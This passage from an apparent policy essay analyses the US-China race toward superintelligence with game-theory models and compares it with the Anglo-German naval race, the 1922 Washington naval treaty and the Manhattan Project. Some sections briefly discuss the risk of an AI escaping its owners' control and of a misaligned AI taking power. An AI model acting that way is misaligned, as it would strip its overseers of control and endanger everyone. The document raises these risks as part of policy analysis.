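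In all these versions, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries whose interests favour restraint need a way to verify restraint. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

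### Dangers that fall on the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They argue that racing is therefore self-defeating.

Their first reason is that racing could lead to war. A nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to disarm it has good reason to attack the rival's data centres first, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. It could try to hide its AI project, but the project's energy use, supply chains and staff would reveal it. Its rivals might also hold back if they expected to win themselves, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

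Their second reason is loss of control. An AI able to defeat the army of a great power would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, which would leave developers the least time to learn to control it. Their third reason is that the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

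In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint against a racer 0. This is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because each state does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. The argument about war best supports that ranking, because a lone racer would be the target of the attack. If the dangers lowered only the payoff from mutual racing, the states would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

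The premise of decisive advantage also weakens their argument, because it makes coming second look intolerable. In their example, this is why the United States accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe. Assurance could change that decision, since the United States would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. This assumes that governments want survival more than supremacy. A government that wanted to dominate others would put a higher value on being the only one to race.

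Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name four dangers besides takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. These are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical safety research directly addresses only takeover by a misaligned AI. Preventing the others depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which change slowly.

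They also question whether racing helps safety research. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities, and a warning from those tests is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

To show the effect, they start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and that of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that a winner could dominate the world. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

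On those numbers, however, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races, so the table alone gives neither side a reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends more on a further claim, that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. In the table each side treats the other's choice as fixed, but a real government can influence its rival through offers, threats and example. They take no position on how to treat a rival that will race whatever happens, because they think no such rival exists.

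### Whether there is a prize to win

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, partly because they doubt that leading would bring lasting military or commercial gains. They say a country could win a military race permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that even very advanced AI could remove the threat of retaliation, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could enter. Commercial gains also seem temporary to them, because users can switch between AI models according to price and convenience, and a model, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to one person because others use it.

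If they are right, losing is worth nearly as much as winning, and racing is unattractive even at moderate risk. If losing is worth 95 and the risks stay at the first column's 5%, 20% and 30%, mutual restraint is worth about 93, racing alone 80, lone restraint 76 and mutual racing 68, so each side would hold back no matter what the other did. This may describe two companies in the same country better than two hostile states. A company that comes second loses customers, but its staff and owners do not fall under foreign rule.

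Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by imagining AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get fifteen levels ahead, a country would have to stop rivals from stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres, and AI companies' defences are too weak to guarantee either.

Self-improving AI is still the main threat to this argument. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, and they reply that a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. That would be true only if the leader had not already disabled its rival in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid self-improvement would make AI harder to control, so the first country to achieve it might not end up with the power.

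It is also not certain that both superpowers are racing to superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers gave away many leading models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The United States has meanwhile set up its Super Intelligence Force, so the evidence from 2025 now fits China better than the United States. If China is not racing, an American push to win could provoke it to start.

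### If nobody builds it

In the tables at the start of this section, restraint still produces a winner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers a complete halt, in which neither side builds superintelligence and nothing changes. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the harm done by a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If the other side has halted, a lone builder expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while joining the halt is worth 0. Halting is better if

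*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Ash had thought that deterrence would work only if the risk were well above 50%. In this model, that would be right only for someone who thought a catastrophe was less bad than winning was good.

The formula leaves out the value of losing because nobody loses under a complete halt. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, as it can when restraint only slows the race. But this fear still raises the confidence each side needs in the other. The result also depends on whose gains count. One reader replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning very highly.

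In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) examines how the danger changes when a second party joins in. In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one, and so on. A player that starts the process gains 1, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both players.

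If the damage adds up, the second process is as harmful as the first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. When *r* is above 1, a player that starts a process harms itself more than it gains, so it should hold back whatever the other does. If instead such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger. A player whose rival has already started then gains 1 by joining in, however large *r* is. This makes the game a stag hunt when *r* is above 1. When *r* is below 1, both players are better off going ahead, so this version is never a prisoner's dilemma.

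Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains no safety by not lighting any, but neither would light them if living there alone. He thinks neighbours could end up in this position through habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and one day the shops sold only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect one another to keep going because doing so used to be less dangerous.

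### A catastrophe that fails to deter

The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion from the same feature. Two states are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability *q*, in which case the leader gets a prize *V* and the follower gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

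leader: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *q*)*D*.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever *qV* > *I*.

For example, let the prize be 100, the cost of deployment 10, the chance of success 50% and the loss from ruin 200. The leader expects to lose 60, while the follower expects to lose 100. A state that thinks its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. If the loss from ruin is 2,000 instead, the leader expects to lose 960 and the follower 1,000, so the advantage of going first is still 40. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss the suicide region. When the loss from ruin is 200, the region runs from 20 to 220, and a worse catastrophe raises the upper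 limit.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 40% chance of succeeding, leading scores 60 points higher than following. This advantage grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the people who most fear one may be the most eager to go first.

Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could require the leader to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed AI without a safety certificate. In the example, the collateral would have to be 400, twice what one state would lose from ruin, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. The states could instead share the prize, as under the windfall clause. The leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both states together only if the follower received about 48% of the prize. Tan expects verification to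 calm the race while both states are far from AGI but to set off a sprint near the end, when the state behind can see it is about to lose.

He doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But the states in his model only compare deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If both waited, each would get 0. In the example, a state that deployed anyway would face an expected loss of 60, so the size of the catastrophe would deter it. A joint wait could still fail if the prize grew beyond 220 before safety improved, because deploying alone would then be worth the risk.

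Tan explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in similar terms. He says they describe countries that have yet to choose whether to race, while his own account is of a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interests. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but its AI is perfectly safe. The researchers measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

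For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | A mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe costs at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

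Both states race below the first threshold. Between the first and second thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence favours a pause, because each state is less sure that cutting corners would let it win.

In an unequal contest, the leader can pause while its rival races, so the leader's caution alone would not produce a moratorium. Suppose the leader is ahead by slightly more than the boost that racing provides, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses even if its rival races. The rival races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it would stop only if a catastrophe were about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

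Tan assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, as do Roussel and colleagues, but they differ on what a state achieves by holding back alone. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead, so the danger is the same. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, the chance of catastrophe in an equal contest with little uncertainty is 15% if both states race, 12.3% if one pauses and zero if both pause. A lone pause lowers the risk because the paused state might still win, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, even that small reduction is worth having.

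If a lone pause left the risk at 15%, no catastrophe would be bad enough to make pausing the best response to a rival that races. A mutual pause could still be stable, since it would remove the risk. Tan's stronger result therefore depends on his assumption that if one state waits, the other will go ahead. That assumption is reasonable when a state cannot see what its rival is doing, but much less reasonable when each state can confirm that the other has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can see and respond to each other's moves, the prospect of a shared disaster does deter them from racing.

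The moratorium model probably understates how hard restraint is. In the model, a paused state that wins runs no risk, and the contest ends as soon as either state builds superintelligence. In reality, the loser might go on to build its own, less safely. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

They think the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a grave danger. They cite opinion polls, warnings signed by leading researchers in 2023, that year's international summit at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. But Arbel and Tokson point out that President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office. Hegseth has since said that moving too slowly is a greater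 risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

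## The battleship race and the naval treaty of 1922

Governments tried twice in the early twentieth century to end a battleship race by agreement. Britain and Germany failed before the First World War. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy succeeded, and their treaty lasted about fourteen years. Both supporters and opponents of an AI treaty now cite the 1922 treaty.

### Britain and Germany

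By 1900 Britain imported 58% of the calories its people ate, and it kept a navy at least as large as the next two combined. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the German naval office in 1897, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He did not expect to defeat the British navy, but he reasoned that Britain would lose so many ships destroying a fleet of that size that it would be vulnerable to France or Russia. He hoped Britain would then have to treat Germany as an equal. The German parliament agreed in 1898 to pay for eleven battleships, and in 1900 it passed a second navy law that doubled the planned fleet.

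In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which cost about £1.8 million and carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. The reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. It outclassed every navy's older ships, including Britain's, so Britain's large lead in those ships counted for less. Germany's third navy law, passed that May, raised spending by 35% to build two dreadnoughts and an armoured cruiser each year. A fourth law in 1908 raised the rate from three large ships a year to four.

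Each side thought it was defending itself. German leaders feared a surprise attack like Britain's in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office argued that Germany's intentions hardly mattered, because its fleet would threaten Britain either way. This was a security dilemma, though Tirpitz also wanted influence and the Kaiser wanted prestige.

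Bad information made the race worse. Late in 1908 Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned London that the Germans had started one more battleship than their law allowed. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had only asked for its 1909 contract early, to keep its workers employed. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, feared that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and asked for at least six new ships. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted to spend the money on social reform and argued for four. The Conservatives demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait!" The government ordered four and then four more. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, about half as many as the Admiralty had feared.

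Both governments looked for a way out of the race, partly because of the expense. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. In 1912 its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain would stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain refused because it was already ahead and saw nothing to gain. Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Germany would skip three ships and Britain five. He repeated the offer in 1913, but Germany never accepted a holiday, which would have preserved the British lead that Tirpitz had spent fifteen years trying to reduce.

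Germany then largely dropped out of the race without any agreement, because Russia was enlarging its army and Germany needed the money for its own. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour). Counts for Germany range from 17 to 22, partly because several ships were just entering service. The two fleets fought only one major battle, at Jutland in 1916, and it settled little. German submarines, which had hardly featured in the race, did far more harm to Britain than German battleships did.

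### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, tried to describe such races mathematically. His main work for decades was meteorology, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Let *x* be the arms of one state and *y* those of its rival. Richardson's equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to its rival's arms, so a large *k* means a nervous state. The term −*ax* is the burden of the arms it already has, which slows further buying. The constant *g* is positive if grievance or ambition would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed rival, and negative if the state feels goodwill. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with *l*, *b* and *h* in place of *k*, *a* and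 *g*.

Suppose the rival adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first state adds arms until the extra burden balances the extra fear, which takes *k*/*a* units. The rival answers each of those with *l*/*b* units of its own. The original unit has therefore provoked *kl*/*ab* more. If that is less than 1, which means

*ab* > *kl*,

each round of reactions is smaller than the one before, and the arms settle at

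*x* = (*kh* + *bg*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

For example, let *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 1. Here *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1, and both sides settle at 3/3 = 1. If they start with nothing, each has 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three.

If both states are more nervous, with *k* = *l* = 3 and the other values unchanged, each unit of arms provokes 1.5 units in reply. *kl* is then 9, and there is no level of arms at which the two can settle. Starting with no arms, each state has 1.7 units after one unit of time, 19 after three and 147 after five.

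If the same two sides feel goodwill instead of grievance, with *g* and *h* at −1 instead of 1, their arms dwindle away when their combined total is below 2 and grow without limit when it is above 2. Scrapping enough weapons could therefore end the race for good, whereas it only delays the race if the grievances are positive.

Richardson tested the idea on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined military spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases, plotted against the total, fell almost exactly on a straight line, as the equations predict if the two sides react alike. But he had only four increases to plot, and other kinds of accelerating growth would look much the same. Later researchers who applied such equations to American and Soviet budgets often found that each side's own previous budget predicted its spending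 better than its rival's spending did. Some studies of India and Pakistan found clearer evidence that the two countries reacted to each other.

The equations fit the Anglo-German race only in part. Britain reacted strongly to Germany, but German laws fixed shipbuilding years ahead, and Germany slowed down because of Russia, which a two-country model leaves out. The equations also assume that each side reacts immediately to what the other has now, but in 1909 Britain was reacting to ships it thought Germany might have three years later. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), part of a line of work that adds time lags, also includes the effects of propaganda.

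### The bargain of 1922

After the war the winners began to race one another. The United States had plans for a fleet of 50 modern battleships. Japan was building towards eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain planned four of each, with more to follow.

President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington, which opened on 12 November 1921. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, skipped the speech of welcome and listed by name the ships he wanted scrapped. The United States, Britain and Japan eventually agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). One of them was the American battleship *Washington*, which had been launched ten weeks before the conference. The US Navy sank the unfinished hull as a target in 1924.

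The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (The World and Japan, 1922) capped each navy's total tonnage. One of its aims, according to the preamble, was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The capital ship figures in the table below match the official text published by the British foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1924).

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
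|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for capital ships was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches, and no carrier could exceed 27,000 tons, though each country could build two of up to 33,000. The parties also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, *Mutsu*, because schoolchildren had helped to pay for it, so the treaty let the United States and Britain complete two ships each to match.

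### Why they could agree

All three leading powers wanted to save money. Britain's economy had shrunk by 9.7% in 1921, and its newspapers were attacking warships as wasteful. In the United States, Senator William Borah led a campaign in Congress for cuts. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told his parliament that the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future".

Maurer and Maurer put more weight on American power. Harding said privately that if the other countries refused, the United States would race in earnest. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, said of such a contest that "we are simply not up to it". Britain and Japan both expected to lose a race to the United States, and Congress did not want to pay for one, so all three countries preferred a treaty. In 1912, by contrast, Britain was winning and Germany still hoped to catch up.

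Battleships were also easy to count. A shipyard needed years to build one and could not hide a 200-metre hull from foreign attachés and newspapers, so the treaty worked without inspectors. Only three of the five navies were large enough to upset the treaty, which left few interests to reconcile. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific. This made Japan safer in its own waters and a smaller fleet easier for it to accept.

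The size of that fleet was the hardest question. Japanese planners thought they needed 70% of the American tonnage because they expected to fight the US Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other. If the Americans had split ten ships evenly between the two oceans, Japan would have had seven ships against five in the first battle at 70%, but only six against five at 60%.

American codebreakers helped to settle the ratio. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret office in New York, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. In a telegram dated 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65% if they could not get 70%, and, failing that, to accept 60% if the Pacific bases stayed as they were. Hughes held out, and Japan accepted 60%. The difference between 70% and 60% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The codebreaking improved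 the American terms, but Japan would probably have signed something anyway, since Tokyo had also told its delegates in that telegram to avoid a clash. Yardley published the story in 1931, and his book angered many Japanese who already thought the ratio humiliating.

### Cruisers and the end of the treaty

Hughes had wanted to cap cruisers and destroyers as well. Britain asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire's sea routes while allowing the United States only 300,000, and the proposal failed. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused. The treaty therefore put no limit on how many smaller warships a country could have. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches.

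Navies soon treated that maximum as a minimum and competed to build 10,000-ton "treaty cruisers". Italy cheated by building some that weighed more than 11,000 tons. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes the lack of restrictions on ships below 10,000 tons as the treaty's most notable gap. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to close it. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936.

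Navies went on competing in cruisers, but a cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so the treaty still saved money. Its effect on aircraft carriers mattered more in the long run. The treaty let navies convert some of the hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, and Japan turned two into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In 1941 aircraft from both ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where their main targets were battleships.

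Any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Maurer and Maurer trace the decision to the Great Depression, which turned Americans' attention to problems at home. The threat that the United States would outbuild Japan had helped to produce the treaty. Japanese naval leaders still knew that the United States could do so, but they no longer believed that it would.

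*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, takes this as a warning against binding agreements on AI. It argues that the other navies had spent years designing ships around limits that Japan then ignored, so the treaty favoured the country most willing to leave. Japan did gain a head start, which partly supports this argument. But the notice period gave the others time to prepare, and Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Once the United States started building in earnest, Japan could not keep up. Maurer and Maurer think this is why Japan attacked before the new American ships were ready.

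### What an AI treaty could count

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the Washington treaty as a relevant precedent because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed. The nearest equivalent of its tonnage limits would be a cap on the compute a developer may use to train a model.

Large data centres resemble shipyards in some ways, since they draw a great deal of power, need cooling and take months to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are, and proposes gathering most AI chips into monitored sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort that included installing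 special hardware there.

R Street replies that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Compute measures an AI model less well than tonnage measured a battleship, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Finke accepts that a cap would not stop progress, since better algorithms and training data would still improve models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run if it has more compute to reason with when it answers. A cap on training could lead developers to shift their effort to these improvements, as the 1922 treaty led navies to build cruisers. Tonnage also became a worse measure of naval strength as aircraft improved, but this took about twenty years, whereas an AI limit might need revising every few months.

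Chips are also harder to classify than warships. A battleship had no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can switch between commercial and military work within a day. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when weapons are easy to tell apart from civilian technology. A country could confirm that a rival's battleship existed without looking inside it. To check what a cluster is doing, Daley explains, an inspector may need to see how its chips connect, how busy they are and what they are running. That could reveal commercial secrets and show how fast a country could mobilise its computers for war. If the country restricts access to protect itself, the other side becomes more doubtful and asks for more access.

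Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and say that nobody can inspect or cap compute. They argue that arms control's counting methods do not suit a general-purpose technology, and they expect China to cheat. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote their article's argument about counting.) They want the United States to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking tools instead. But export controls also require governments to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how buyers evade the controls. Governments that could track chips well enough to make export controls work would also have much of the information that a compute cap needs.

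Time may be a bigger problem than counting. With no battleships to build, Britain's shipyards and armour makers lost much of their capacity in the 1920s and 1930s, which made it harder to rearm quickly. An AI pause could have the opposite effect if countries kept adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. If compute doubled every six months, the follower would need less than six months after two years of the pause, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating would then take more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost becomes too high after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI develops and what each country has at stake,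 but a freeze on new chips would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly, much as the naval holiday slowed rearmament.

Construction speed also affects how much notice a country should give before leaving a treaty. The naval treaty required two years' notice, about as long as a fast shipyard needed to build a battleship. Finke suggests four months for an AI treaty, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time.

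## The atomic bomb and the plan for international ownership

The 1922 treaty limited how many battleships each navy could own. In 1946 American officials proposed a more drastic rule for atomic energy, under which an international authority would own every plant that could make bomb material. The Soviet Union refused, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Supporters of an AI treaty still borrow from that plan. People who want the United States to win the AI race more often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs.

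### Building the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its atoms split. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that such reactions might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed Germany was supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the Americans did not start planning factories until 1942.

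The hardest part of building the bomb was making the explosive. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that suits a bomb, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Because it is slightly lighter, scientists could separate it by pumping uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, spinning the gas in centrifuges, or bending a beam of uranium atoms with magnets. They could also use a nuclear reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

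In May 1942, a committee met to choose among the four methods, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). The committee could not tell which would work, so it recommended pursuing them all. In November, the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge and took the other three straight to full-scale factories, skipping the pilot plants in which engineers normally find faults.

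General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, ran the project from September 1942. His magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed so much wire that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to replace scarce copper. In December 1943 Groves shut down the first production line because dirt in the cooling oil had short-circuited the magnets. The first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. No single method produced enough uranium-235, so Groves fed the output of one plant into another.

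*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Gosling gives about $2.2 billion. Oak Ridge took 63% of Wellerstein's total, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed the bombs, took only 4%. In 1941 a scientific committee had estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the separation plants eventually cost about $1 billion.

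About 130,000 people worked on the project. Gosling also writes that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the country, but Wellerstein cites power records that put the share at about 0.9%.

Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more an industrial achievement than a scientific one. German physicists understood much of the science, but Germany never began to build the factories needed to make a bomb.

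Secrecy made the haste possible. As long as the White House backed him, Groves could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven methods without defending them in public. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, some residents of the three sites had only 30 days to leave their homes. Many workers did not know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, so they could not ask whether the project was still needed.

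### The German programme

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence from Germany. He assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and had started earlier. The warning also helped him argue for speeding up the American project.

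At about the same time, the Germans looked at the same science and decided against a large programme, because they thought a bomb would take an immense effort and wrongly believed that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The Americans mistakenly thought Germany was still competing and raced to build a bomb first.

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that their evidence was indirect and that he could not accept it as final while other explanations remained possible. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, reported that captured documents and laboratories showed Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves still seems not to have been sure until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials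 in the spring of 1945.

His caution is easy to understand with a little arithmetic. Let *C* be the cost of continuing, *L* the loss if Germany alone had a bomb, and *p* the chance that it was building one. If an American bomb would prevent that loss, continuing is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If losing to a rival would do a thousand times more damage than a weapons program costs, a 0.1% chance of losing is enough to justify continuing the program. No intelligence service could be 99.9% certain that it had missed nothing, so a government that reasons this way will rarely stop because of reassuring intelligence about its rival.

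By then Japan was also a target. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told him in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to bomb Japan instead of Germany. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but when he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense. Wellerstein describes a gradual change in the bomb's purpose, from deterring the use of a German bomb to attacking a country that had none.

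Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because Germany was out of the race. *Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security officers who had wrongly suspected him of spying made him promise not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

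Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so news about Germany could not have changed them. He thought that most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This account relies on Rotblat's memory forty years later, and Wellerstein notes that other motives may have contributed to his departure.

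### Wrong guesses about the Soviet Union

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb, expecting it too late. A US report, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton contrasts this error of almost four years with the correct judgement about Germany in 1944.

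The Americans later overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched the first satellite. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) gave the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply lowered the numbers. The US Air Force disagreed with the other agencies in both the 1960 and 1961 estimates.

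| Date of estimate | Joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 between mid-1959 and mid-1960, and 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | |
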